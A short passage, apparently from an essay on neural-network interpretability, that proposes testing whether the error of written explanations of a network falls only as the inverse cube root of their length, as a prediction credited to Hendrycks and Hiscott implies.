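Researchers could test the other predictions by writing explanations of the same network at several lengths and using each one to predict the network's answers to unusual inputs. If the error fell only as the inverse cube root of the length, halving the error would take eight times as many words, and an accurate explanation would soon be too long to read. If a few pages removed nearly all of the error, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be wrong. A new formalism would sharply reduce the length needed for the same accuracy, as happened when one formula for entropy replaced separate rules for heating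 and mixing.
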